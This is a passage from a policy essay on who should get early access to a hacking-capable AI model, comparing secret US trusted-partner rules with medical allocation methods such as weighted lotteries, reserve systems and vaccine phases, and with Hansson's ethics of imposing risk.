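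The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and appears to have remained so in early December. By then the administration was giving more public attention to the White House Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed it and agreed dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees. The commitments cover how companies control their models and don't set out how an outside organisation can get access to one.

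### What the government has reason to keep secret

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling", and Forlini could not establish the reason. But there is a decent case for keeping parts of the procedure secret. If developers knew the questions in the hacking test, they could train a model on them and the result would mean little. If they knew the threshold, they could tune a model to score just below it, though this matters less while the review is voluntary. A full list of trusted partners would show spies and criminals whose logins to steal. And if the NSA turned down an applicant because it knew that a foreign intelligence service had broken into the applicant's network, giving the reason could reveal how the NSA found out.

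These arguments justify keeping secret the test, the threshold, some partners' names and the reasons for some refusals. They seem much weaker as reasons to withhold the criteria for becoming a partner, which office decides, how long a decision takes or how many applicants the office has refused. Anthropic publishes the security controls it requires for its higher tiers of cyber access. Applicants can adapt to a published rule, but a company that introduces phishing-resistant logins just to qualify has still become harder to break into. Criteria that applicants can satisfy with words alone are more of a problem, but secrecy probably wouldn't fix them, because well-connected applicants would find out what to write.

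### Four criteria that the government could publish

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed criteria for trusted partners in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In it, Mingyan (Iris) Liu points out that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible while the government has no established criteria. Liu wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The four proposed criteria are an applicant's mission, its security capacity, whether the public benefit it offers matches its commercial advantage, and whether its use of the model can be audited.

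Judging applicants by their mission suits the purpose of the order because it is based on what an organisation does rather than its size. But most large companies do several things. A bank keeps payments running and also trades shares for profit, and its programmers may work on both systems. If it only has to describe its mission, it will mention the payments and leave out the trading. A company with no obvious public function could set up a small security subsidiary and apply in its name. NIST could prevent some of this by making applicants name the systems they intend to examine and letting them use the AI only on those systems. Anthropic already does something similar by restricting approved users to their own organisation's systems.

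Security capacity is easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a company uses controlled devices and vets its staff. But the requirement remains vague until NIST says how much security is enough. A company might pass by protecting one well-equipped team, which then emails the model's findings to colleagues with much weaker protection. An inspector would therefore need to check who receives the findings as well as who can log in. A high standard would also exclude many of the rural hospitals and local utilities that the order mentions. They might do better with a scanning service such as Claude Security, since they would not need to guard direct access to the model.

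The criterion that weighs public benefit against commercial advantage is the hardest of the four to apply. Suppose a security firm uses a model to repair hospital systems and wins 200 new customers because it has early access. The repairs benefit the public, but they are also what the firm sells, and they have no obvious unit in common with the new contracts. It is also unclear whether "matched" means that the benefit must exceed the advantage or only be in some proportion to it. The applicant knows most about both and has a strong incentive to exaggerate the benefit and play down the advantage. NIST could avoid much of the guesswork by turning this criterion into a duty that applies after admission. For example, a partner might lose its access if it finds a flaw in shared software and doesn't report it within a week of finding it. Officials can check that without having to predict the company's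 profits.

Auditability is less precise than it sounds because it depends on who the auditor is and what the auditor can see. A partner that pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Even complete logs of a partner's sessions with the model would not show an employee noting down a flaw and exploiting it from a home computer. If only officials with security clearances could read the audits, the government could check how its partners had behaved, but the public could not judge whether it had chosen them well.

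Liu also wants someone to check the hacking test, because the NSA director has authority over both the standard and its application. Liu suggests government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't depend on developers for money. These centres seem well placed to catch a technical mistake in the test but, because they depend on the government, less well placed to resist an official who wants a particular result.

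All four criteria cover who should have access, but Hurel argues that an accountable system must also settle how and when. Hurel considers "trusted partner" a political designation used in place of a technical one, because it doesn't specify what the partner can do with the model. A partner might be able to chat with the public version or run the model without safeguards, for a week or indefinitely. Hurel would apply established information security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires and ending it when the task is done.

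Hurel applies this test to the government too, and asks whether a cyber review needs at least 30 days or whether that was simply the period that "proved negotiable". The order's history suggests that bargaining played at least some part. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14.

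### Should a government make the choice?

The strongest reason to involve a government is that it knows things companies don't. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has penetrated a particular supplier, or that attackers are preparing to target water companies. Anthropic can check an applicant's registration number and ask for references, but it can't easily learn either of these things.

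A government also has public authority, since many of the people who could be harmed through a partner's leaked login can vote, even though they have no say in the developer's decision. The Center for American Progress, a sharp critic of the administration's approach, accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It objects that the president has taken control without explicit authority from Congress and under rules that outsiders can't see. Voters can't easily hold officials to account for secret choices and criteria.

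Governments don't earn money from selling the models, which should make them more impartial than the developers. But under the order, the developer and the government choose partners together, so the developer can still put forward its best customers. The government also has its own interests. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Some of those agencies break into foreign computers, so they may prefer that some flaws stay unfixed. Hurel adds that Trump and other officials have favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies, which would give it a financial interest.

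Critics worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. None of the administration's critics has named an actual partner that it admitted for political reasons. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, after disagreements over military uses of its models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". That made the June directive look like retaliation. Two weeks later, however, the government restricted OpenAI too, and a source told Axios that the reason was the "Mythos-like" capability of GPT-5.6. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the process was less unfair than it might have been, although he still expected Anthropic to face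 more suspicion. The lack of a proven case isn't very reassuring, because the secrecy would make any favouritism difficult to detect.

The usual worry about regulation is *capture*, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The August meeting gives some grounds for this worry, because the largest developers read the rules while most of their smaller competitors did not. Hurel is more concerned that governments could gain control of the companies. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates alone with a government that can ban its products and could also be a lucrative customer, so it may let officials shape what it sells and to whom. If all developers worked under the same published rules, each could more easily refuse a request that went beyond those rules.

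The intelligence argument supports giving governments a veto over particular applicants rather than control of the whole list. Officials could tell a developer that they have reason to distrust an applicant, and the developer would judge the others by published criteria. Officials might still abuse the veto, but an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine a few dozen refusals a year much more easily than every admission.

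### How other governments have acted

The European Union also claims access to models, but under published law. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. Developers can therefore read in advance what the office may ask for and on what legal basis. However, the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and Hurel reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The powers cover only access for the EU and its experts, so the EU cannot use them to choose which hospitals or banks receive an American model first.

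Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models without choosing who can use them. Other responses aim to reduce dependence on American developers. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed measures to expand its own AI infrastructure. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government that runs its own copy of an open model can decide who uses it without asking the US government, although it may have to accept a weaker model.

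## Which fairness principles guide the allocation of scarce goods?

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has explained in detail which idea of fairness guides its choice of recipients. Doctors and health officials have argued about such ideas for decades, because they often have fewer organs, intensive-care beds or vaccine doses than patients who need them. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles for these choices and sorts them into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, producing the greatest total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness.

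They distinguish two kinds of faulty principle. An *insufficient* principle leaves out something that matters, but it can still form part of a larger system. A *flawed* principle counts something that shouldn't matter, such as wealth, and would spoil any system that included it. They reject ability to pay from the start as a way to allocate life-saving treatment. They also deny that doctors can avoid the ethical question by appealing to "medical need". A doctor can estimate how long a patient would live with a new liver, but the estimate doesn't determine whether the patient who would live longest should get it. Similarly, an AI company can count how many people use an applicant's software, but the count doesn't determine whether the applicant with the most users should get early access.

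### Eight principles and the objections to them

A lottery gives everyone an equal chance. It is quick, hard to corrupt and requires little information about the candidates. But it treats a patient who would gain 40 years of life the same as one who would gain four months. An AI developer using a lottery would draw names from all the applicants that passed its security checks, so a company whose software runs on a billion phones would have the same chance as one with 30 customers. Persad and colleagues consider lotteries insufficient but would still use them to choose between roughly equal candidates.

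First come, first served favours people who hear early, travel quickly and can queue without losing pay or finding childcare. Persad and colleagues therefore call it flawed, although it can look like a natural lottery. If a developer admitted organisations in the order they applied, a bank with lobbyists in Washington might apply within hours and a rural hospital weeks later. Doctors sometimes defend the rule because it spares them from taking a ventilator away from a patient already using it. Anthropic could similarly defend letting the Glasswing members move to its top tier without a new review.

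Treating the sickest first helps those in the most immediate danger, but it doesn't take into account whether the treatment will work. The sickest patients today are also not always the worst off, because a patient with slowly worsening liver disease may end up in a worse position than today's emergency case if no liver is available later. The principle rewards exaggeration too. Some transplant centres, for example, misrepresented their patients' health to get organs. For AI access, this principle would put organisations with the weakest systems, or those already under attack, at the front. Some of them would have no engineers to fix the flaws the model found, and all applicants would have a reason to overstate how exposed they were.

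The other way to favour the worst off is to treat the youngest first, since they have had the least life. Taken strictly, this puts a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong because the 20-year-old has a more developed personality and has begun projects that death would cut short. Organisations have no close equivalent of age, but a developer could favour those that have had the least access so far, and move applicants that missed out on earlier models up the list.

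Saving the most lives seems to need little defence when the lives are alike, but it is unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live ten years each. Counting years of life favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30, but leaves out how many years each person has already had. A developer that gave early access based only on the number of people protected would start with the largest software makers, more or less as Anthropic did in April. One that also considered how much protection each person gained, and for how long, might prefer a water company with engineers ready to make repairs.

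*Instrumental value* means giving priority to people who will help others. Health officials may vaccinate workers in a vaccine factory first because they can then make more vaccine, not because their lives count for more. But whoever defines usefulness may favour people like themselves. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle that rationed dialysis machines considered patients' social worth, and critics attacked them for favouring parents and churchgoers. In AI, this principle supports giving early access to software maintainers and security firms whose repairs reach everyone else. It fits Anthropic's choice of partners better than need does, since Microsoft and Apple were not among the organisations least able to protect themselves.

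*Reciprocity* rewards past contributions, as when a former organ donor gets priority for a transplant. Officials may have to ask intrusive questions to decide who deserves the reward, and it doesn't necessarily do any future good. An AI developer could use this principle to favour volunteers who had maintained important code for years without pay. Persad and colleagues would reserve it for irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices, which would probably exclude most companies that tested an earlier model.

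They conclude that any acceptable system must combine several principles, because each one leaves out something that matters. Their proposal, the *complete lives system*, combines youngest first, prognosis (how long a patient is likely to live after treatment), saving the most lives and lotteries, and adds instrumental value in public health emergencies. It gives people between about 15 and 40 the best chance of treatment. They respond to the charge of ageism by arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so each person gets a turn at being favoured. This argument is much weaker for organisations, because a small electricity company doesn't usually grow into a company like Microsoft.

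Combining principles also requires deciding how much weight each should have, which is hard, and Persad and colleagues accept that this makes allocation more controversial. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* points out that other ethicists dispute many of their positions. But Persad and colleagues are surely right that people will accept the results only if they can understand, discuss and revise the rules. Because the US framework for covered frontier models is unpublished, it would fail that test whatever principles it contains.

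### Broome on claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome gives a reason for using lotteries even when the candidates are not equal. As Sharadin (2016) explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of those claims. For Broome, a claim is something owed to the person, unlike other reasons for giving them the good.

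Suppose two patients want the same medicine and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's. With six doses that each do some good, the fair division is four and two. A single dose can't be divided, so Broome recommends a weighted lottery instead. Each candidate's chance of getting the dose is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of everyone's claims, which here gives chances of two-thirds and one-third. Giving the dose directly to the patient with the stronger claim would leave the other patient, who is also owed something, without even a chance of getting it.

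Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Pouring a medicine down the drain would then be perfectly fair to two people with equal claims to it, but it would help neither of them, so we have to weigh fairness against other values. If a doctor can save either one person or five, tossing a coin gives all six an equal chance, but the four extra lives may well be a good enough reason not to toss it.

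Some philosophers object that nobody could calculate the weights for a weighted lottery, because it's hard to say what would make one patient's claim exactly twice as strong as another's. Others think that a chance of getting a good is a poor substitute for the good itself, and that chances should count only after an allocator has made the outcome as fair as possible. Both objections seem reasonable, but hospitals that reject weighted lotteries still have to decide how much each consideration matters, and they may do it less openly.

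Broome's theory, applied to AI, would give every suitable applicant a chance of admission in proportion to its claim. But it is doubtful that a company has any claim to another company's product. If Microsoft's repairs would protect a billion people, Anthropic has a strong reason to admit Microsoft but does not owe it admission. Any claims more plausibly belong to the people whose data and hospitals are at risk. An organisation's chance of admission would then depend on whom it protects and how badly they need protection, not on its own commercial interest.

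### Two weighted lotteries in Pennsylvania

Lotteries are rare in health care, but *Lottery or Triage?* gives the example of Oregon, which used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. When the antiviral drug remdesivir was scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic, several US states supplied it on request or first come, first served, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*.

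The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital group, ran a weighted lottery instead. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, report that 21 hospitals had 55 courses of remdesivir for 93 eligible patients over 24 days. Staff set a baseline chance by dividing the expected supply by the expected number of patients, and then adjusted it for each patient:

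- 25% higher for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods
- 25% higher for frontline essential workers, such as nurses and bus drivers
- 50% lower for patients likely to die within a year from another condition
- 50% lower for patients already on a ventilator or a similar machine, for whom the drug seemed to work less well

The percentages apply to the baseline, so a 25% increase on a 50% chance adds 12.5 percentage points. For example, a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood would have a chance of 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 75%. A computer then picks a number from 1 to 100, and the aide gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower.

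Compared with an unweighted lottery, the average chance of getting the drug rose from 47% to 60% for essential workers and from 48% to 57% for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, and fell from 42% to 26% for those near the end of life. The hospitals used all 55 courses. With only 93 patients, this is better evidence that hospitals can run such a lottery than that it improves health. Black and white patients got the drug at about the same rate (61% and 59%). However, White and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates may not be enough to reduce existing differences in death rates.

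UPMC later held a much larger lottery for an antibody treatment that helped protect people with weak immune systems. It had 450 doses for 10,834 people in the highest-risk group. According to *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023), the organisers rejected both first come, first served and referral by doctors because neither would give everyone a real opportunity. Instead, the organisers found eligible patients through medical records and entered people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice. These people won 29.1% of the doses, compared with an expected 16.6% in an unweighted lottery.

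But only 125 of the 450 winners received the treatment. Another 181 declined it and 86 didn't answer repeated phone calls. Only three of the 41 Black patients who won a dose received it, even though UPMC had offered transport and opened 22 treatment centres. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods fared better, making up 28.8% of recipients. A developer that runs a lottery for small utilities could have the same problem if the winners distrust the offer or have nobody free to use the model. It should count how many organisations use their access as well as how many it admits.

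### From principles to phases

The National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), written by a committee of experts for government officials, sorted the United States population into groups for vaccination. A lottery for each patient would have been impractical on that scale. The committee began with three ethical principles: maximum benefit, equal concern for every person, and reducing health inequities. It added fairness, transparency and reliance on evidence as principles for the procedure.

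These are too general to tell a nurse whom to vaccinate on Monday morning. The committee therefore translated them into four risks: catching the virus, becoming seriously ill or dying, harming society by being absent from work, and infecting others. It rated each group as high, medium or low on each risk and arranged the groups in phases:

| Phase | Main groups |
|---|---|
| 1a | High-risk health workers and first responders |
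| 1b | People with two or more serious underlying conditions; older people in care homes or crowded housing |
| 2 | Teachers, critical workers in high-risk settings, people with moderate conditions, people in prisons and homeless shelters, all other older people |
| 3 | Young adults, children, workers in other important industries |
| 4 | Everyone else |

Phase 1a covered about 5% of the population, and all of Phase 1 covered about 15%. Groups within a phase had equal priority, and the committee thought a lottery could choose among people in the same group if there were too few doses.

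The committee deliberately gave no formula for combining the four risks, so the phases depended heavily on its own judgement. Teachers had the same four ratings as health workers but had to wait until Phase 2. People in homeless shelters had ratings at least as high as those of older people in care homes on every risk, and a higher one for infecting others, yet they also came a phase later. There may be good reasons for these placements, since a three-level scale can hide large differences in the risk of death.

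To reduce inequities, the committee recommended giving priority within every group to people in areas that scored high on an index of social vulnerability. It also suggested that the federal government could hold back some of the supply, for example 10%, for these areas or for local outbreaks. The rest could go to states in proportion to population, because working out a customised share for each would take too long.

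An AI developer could copy this structure. It might admit maintainers of shared software first, operators of power and water systems next and other companies later, and reserve a tenth of the places in each phase for small hospitals and utilities. It would also have to publish how it rated each group, or outsiders couldn't tell whether a judgement like the one about teachers was reasonable.

The National Academies rejected two ideas that Persad and colleagues had at least partly accepted. The committee thought reciprocity was too vague to identify who deserved priority. It also counted deaths rather than lost years of life, partly because counting years might discriminate against older people. In the COVID-19 pandemic this choice made little difference, since people aged 65 to 74 were about 90 times as likely to die as those aged 18 to 29.

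### Sharing between countries

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) took the opposite position on years of life in *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, which proposes the *Fair Priority Model* for sharing vaccines between countries. The model rests on values similar to those of the National Academies: benefiting people and limiting harm, giving priority to the disadvantaged, and showing equal moral concern. But it ranks countries by how much harm each dose would prevent there, instead of ranking occupations and age groups.

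In the first phase, vaccine goes where each dose prevents the most lost years of life. The model uses the same life expectancy for every country, so the death of a 30-year-old counts equally in Peru and Japan. The second phase adds poverty and lost national income to the calculation. In the third phase, countries where the disease is spreading fastest get vaccine first, until every country has enough to stop transmission.

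Emanuel and colleagues let governments favour their own citizens up to a limit. Once a country can keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average, it should release vaccine doses that could prevent substantial harm in countries that can't. By the same reasoning, an American AI developer could give American cyber defenders access first, but should admit foreign ones once further access at home would prevent much less harm than access abroad. This limit is much harder to enforce in cybersecurity, which has no measurement like the infection rate to show when a country has reached it.

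They also object to sharing vaccine by population, as the World Health Organization had proposed for the first 20% of each country's people. Two countries of the same size can have very different death rates, and nobody would distribute HIV drugs without regard to who has HIV. This seems right in principle, but a simple rule may work nearly as well in practice. One modelling study, *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, found that sharing two billion doses by population would be efficient and equitable. A population rule is also quick and gives governments little to dispute.

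*Combatting Covid-19* criticizes the emphasis on early deaths. It appeals to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one, and argues that preventing early deaths instead of later ones breaks this rule. Much of this debate became moot during the pandemic. *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* recounts that rich countries offered vaccines to all their citizens while the poorest countries could not protect even their health workers. A fair formula has little effect if the governments and companies that control the supply don't follow it.

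### Reserving places for particular groups

During the pandemic, the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed another way to combine principles: a *reserve system*, which sets aside fixed shares of places for named groups. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the work grew out of an examination of how officials were applying ethical principles when allocating ventilators and intensive-care beds.

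In a reserve system, each share of the supply can have its own ranking (*Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, 2021). A hospital could fill some ventilator places by chance of survival and others by a lottery among health workers. This avoids having to decide how many points a nurse's job is worth compared with a healthy heart, as a single score would require. The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 model policy for scarce COVID-19 drugs offered hospitals a choice between a weighted lottery and a reserve system.

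A reserve system can hide an important decision, however. Suppose an AI developer has four places and reserves two for small defenders. Five organisations apply, and the developer scores each one:

| Applicant | Size | Score | If it fills reserved places first | If it fills open places first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | 100 | Open place | Open place |
| B | Small | 90 | Reserved place | Open place |
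| C | Large | 80 | Open place | Not admitted |
| D | Small | 70 | Reserved place | Reserved place |
| E | Small | 60 | Not admitted | Reserved place |

If the developer fills the reserved places first, they go to B and D, the small applicants with the highest scores, and A and C take the open places. If it fills the open places first, they go to A and B, and the reserved places go to D and E. Whether C or E gets a place therefore depends on the order, even though the number of reserved places and the scores stay the same.

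A developer with no reserve would also have admitted A, B, C and D, because they have the four highest scores. A developer that fills the reserved places first could truthfully announce that it had set aside half its places for small defenders, even though the reserve did not change who got in. That order makes sense if the aim is to guarantee small defenders at least two places. If the aim is to give them two places beyond any they would win in open competition, the developer should fill the open places first. The order is a policy choice, and applicants need to know it.

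When an applicant qualifies for more than one kind of reserved place, the place they are given can affect who else gets in. Suppose there is one place for a hospital and one for an open-source maintainer, and the only applicants are an ordinary hospital and a hospital that also maintains open-source medical software. If the developer gives the hospital place to the one that maintains software, the ordinary hospital misses out and the maintainer place stays empty. Giving it the maintainer place lets both in. With hundreds of applicants and a dozen categories, a developer would need a computer to find the best arrangement.

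### Computing time for researchers

These rules fit publicly funded computing time for researchers quite directly. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation, with other federal agencies and private partners, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives American researchers and educators computing time, data and AI models. Applicants describe their project and what it needs. The main problem is scarcity, because an hour that one laboratory uses on a chip is unavailable to the others. A model that can break into computers may also harm people who never applied for it.

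Computing time is also divisible, so Broome's proportional rule can often work without a lottery. If three projects with claims in the ratio 3:2:1 shared 12,000 hours, they would get 6,000, 4,000 and 2,000. But if the third project needs 5,000 hours to train a model, 2,000 would be useless to it. The organisers could instead give it a 40% chance of 5,000 hours, an average of 2,000, and let the other two divide the rest.

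The other principles apply with little change. Reviewers can pursue the greatest total benefit by favouring projects likely to produce the most useful science, and use a lottery for proposals they can't rank. Priority to the worst off would favour researchers whose universities have no large computers and can't afford to rent them. Instrumental value would favour projects that build datasets or software for others to use, and reciprocity would favour researchers who had already shared theirs. Even first come, first served is tolerable for very small trial grants, where a careful review could cost more than the computing time.

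A funder could also reserve a share of supercomputer hours for teaching colleges, and would then have to choose whether to fill that share before or after the open competition. Some colleges would need technical help as well, because the hours are of little use to a department where nobody has run a large job.

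## How does the spread of harm differ from the sharing of a scarce good?

A clinic with 100 doses of a vaccine can vaccinate 100 people. Each dose can go to only one person, who gets most of the benefit. Those who miss out stay unprotected, but they are in no more danger than if the doses had gone unused.

Access to a model that is good at hacking differs from a scarce good. If Anthropic has enough computing power, it can usually let both a bank and a hospital use Mythos. But the bank's access can make the hospital safer or less safe, even if the hospital never uses the model. If the bank finds a flaw in software they both run, and the maker fixes it, the hospital is better protected. If a criminal steals the bank's login to Mythos, the hospital is in more danger.

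### The two problems in symbols

Suppose that n people want a scarce good and there are K units of it. Let bᵢ be the benefit that person i would get from one unit, and let xᵢ be 1 if person i gets a unit and 0 if not. An allocator who wants the greatest total benefit has to

**maximise Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ K**

where Σ means adding up over all n people. The solution is to rank people by benefit and go down the list until the K units run out. Someone who prefers a lottery, or priority for the worst off, would rank people differently but would still stop at K.

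For hazardous access, let S be the group of organisations that the developer admits. Then:

- U(S) is the benefit to the admitted organisations themselves.
- G(S) is the protection that everyone else gains from their work.
- p(S) is the probability of serious misuse that early access adds, compared with admitting nobody.
- H is the harm that such misuse would do.

The allocator now has to

**maximise U(S) + G(S) − p(S) × H**

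The last term follows common practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that international guidance on safety standards defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. Professional risk analysts usually multiply the two, as Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). A fuller version would have a separate probability and harm for each kind of misuse, but one pair is enough to show the structure.

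Unless computing power runs short, the developer has no fixed number of places to fill and must decide how many organisations to admit as well as which ones. Suppose serious misuse would do 1,000 units of harm and each new organisation raises its probability by one percentage point. Each admission then adds 10 units of expected harm. A software maintainer whose repairs are worth 2 units to itself and 40 to others should get access, because the total benefit of 42 exceeds that harm. A company that would gain 3 and give others 4 should not, because the total is only 7, even if it is the only applicant left and the developer has idle servers. A clinic has no such reason to withhold a spare dose from someone who could benefit from it.

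Ranking applicants one by one can also fail. For example, two makers of the same web browser might each provide 40 units of protection but only 45 together, because they would find mostly the same flaws. A payments company might provide 30. If all three carry the same risk and the developer admits two, ranking by individual score would select both browser makers, but one browser maker and the payments company would provide 70 units. The developer therefore has to compare groups of applicants, which is harder to do and to explain to the applicant it turns down.

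How much p(S) matters depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If they are about to get an equally capable open model, admitting another hundred companies adds little danger, and excluding those companies mainly leaves them less time to prepare. If attackers have nothing comparable, admitting the same hundred could be reckless.

### Where the two problems come apart

A vaccine's side effects fall on the person who agreed to have it, whereas the victim of a leaked hacking tool may be a patient whose hospital never applied for access. Hansson gives the similar example of a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole gains more than it loses, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. Similarly, the benefits in the formula can exceed the expected harm even if none of the people who benefit are the ones who suffer.

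If a clinic drops a box of vaccine, it loses only that box, but if one company out of fifty lets a thief use its login, the thief can attack people anywhere, including customers of the 49 careful companies. So the chance of serious misuse is at least as high as the chance that the riskiest company causes it, however careful the average company is. Kembery and colleagues warn that for models anyone can download, a poor access decision anywhere creates risks everywhere, possibly forever. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can cut the thief off, so the risk should not last as long, though the thief can still use any flaws already found until someone repairs them.

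The harms can also be *correlated*, meaning that they tend to happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computer systems in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will lose their systems each year, and hardly ever more than 20, so neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. But if all the hospitals run the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it could disable all 1,000 on the same day. If the chance of this is 1% a year, the expected number of failures is still ten a year, but when the attack happens, no hospital will be able to take the others' patients.

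Hansson uses this kind of contrast to show the limits of multiplying probability by harm. If compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. But a single choice might be between a 0.1% risk of an event that kills 50 people and a 10% risk of an event that kills one. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the average favours risking the larger accident. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow the average here unless the choice is one of many decisions made by the same rule. Some catastrophes, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to even out.

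An AI developer could respond by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, or by refusing to let all its partners rely on the same login system. This caution doesn't necessarily mean admitting fewer organisations, because an unfixed flaw in an operating system that every hospital uses also risks a large, correlated harm. A cautious developer has to weigh that risk against the risk of a leak.

Nobody can pass on a dose of vaccine after using it, but a software repair costs almost nothing to copy. Someone outside the programme may therefore gain more from a repair than a company inside it, which weakens the complaint that being left out is like being denied a vaccine. But the repair helps only those who install it. Attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. A hospital that takes six months to install updates may therefore be worse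 off for a while, even though the repair makes most other people safer.

A vaccine protects you at least as well if your neighbour has one too, but a head start over business rivals disappears once they all have early access. Suppose four security firms compete for the same hospital contracts. If only one has early access, it might win $10 million of business from the other three. That money only moves between firms, so an allocator who includes it in U(S) without subtracting the rivals' losses will overstate the benefit of keeping the group small. The favoured firm also has a commercial reason to oppose admitting the others, which it could present as a concern about safety.

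A head start over attackers doesn't shrink when more defenders share it, as a scarce good would. If 50 defenders are looking for flaws before criminals get the tool, one more honest and careful defender makes them all safer. The newcomer reduces their head start only by letting the tool leak. So a developer that says it limits access to protect the head start needs to show that admitting more defenders would lead to more leaks.

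Gains and risks then fall on different groups roughly as follows:

| Group | What it may gain | What it risks | Did it agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Revenue, reputation, reports of faults | Blame and lost customers after a leak | Yes |
| Admitted organisations | Safer systems, an advantage over rivals | Theft of their logins, attacks after another member's leak | Yes, by joining |
| Rivals without access | Repairs to software they share with members | Lost business, attacks after a leak | No |
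| People who rely on software that members repair | Safer services | Attacks before they install the repair, or after a leak | No |
| People who rely on software that no member repairs | Little or nothing | Attacks after a leak | No |

### When may some people bear a risk for the benefit of others?

People in the last row of the table have the best reason to object, because they bear a risk and get almost nothing for it. An absolute right against every risk from other people would support their objection, but it would also rule out driving a car or heating a house with coal. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this problem. The right could apply only above a certain level of risk, or it could sometimes give way to other considerations.

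Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can set the threshold. He quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that a tradition in which stealing even a pin violates someone's rights has no natural point below which a harm stops counting. Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to any risk and asks when that right may be overridden.

He rejects the rule in the formula above, under which a risk is acceptable whenever the total benefits are greater, because it lets an allocator endanger one person for another's benefit. He also rejects the opposite rule, that every risk must bring a greater benefit to the person exposed to it, because it would let you stop all traffic on the grounds that a stranger's driving does you no good. People can avoid this problem by trading risks. Other drivers endanger you and you endanger them, but all of you are better off being free to drive.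 The trade can also be indirect. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while one of its customers lives near a factory that makes something you do buy.

Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore settles on a stricter rule, under which we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits her and shares its advantages fairly.

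Glasswing probably meets this standard for its own members. Microsoft and Google endanger each other by holding logins that someone might steal, and each benefits from the other's repairs. For a hospital patient, it depends on the hospital's software. If the hospital runs Windows and installs updates promptly, she gets a share of the protection in return for the risk. If it depends on an old records system that nobody maintains, she gets very little, and the developer would need to offer the hospital something else to justify the arrangement to her.

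Hansson's rule is vague about how much of society belongs to the "system". A developer could say that the patient benefits from AI in medicine, or from a stronger economy, and that these benefits outweigh the danger of a leak. With a system that broad, the developer could justify almost anything. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail. Still, it requires the developer to give reasons why this particular patient may be exposed to the risk, not just to show that the risk is worthwhile overall.

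#### Consent

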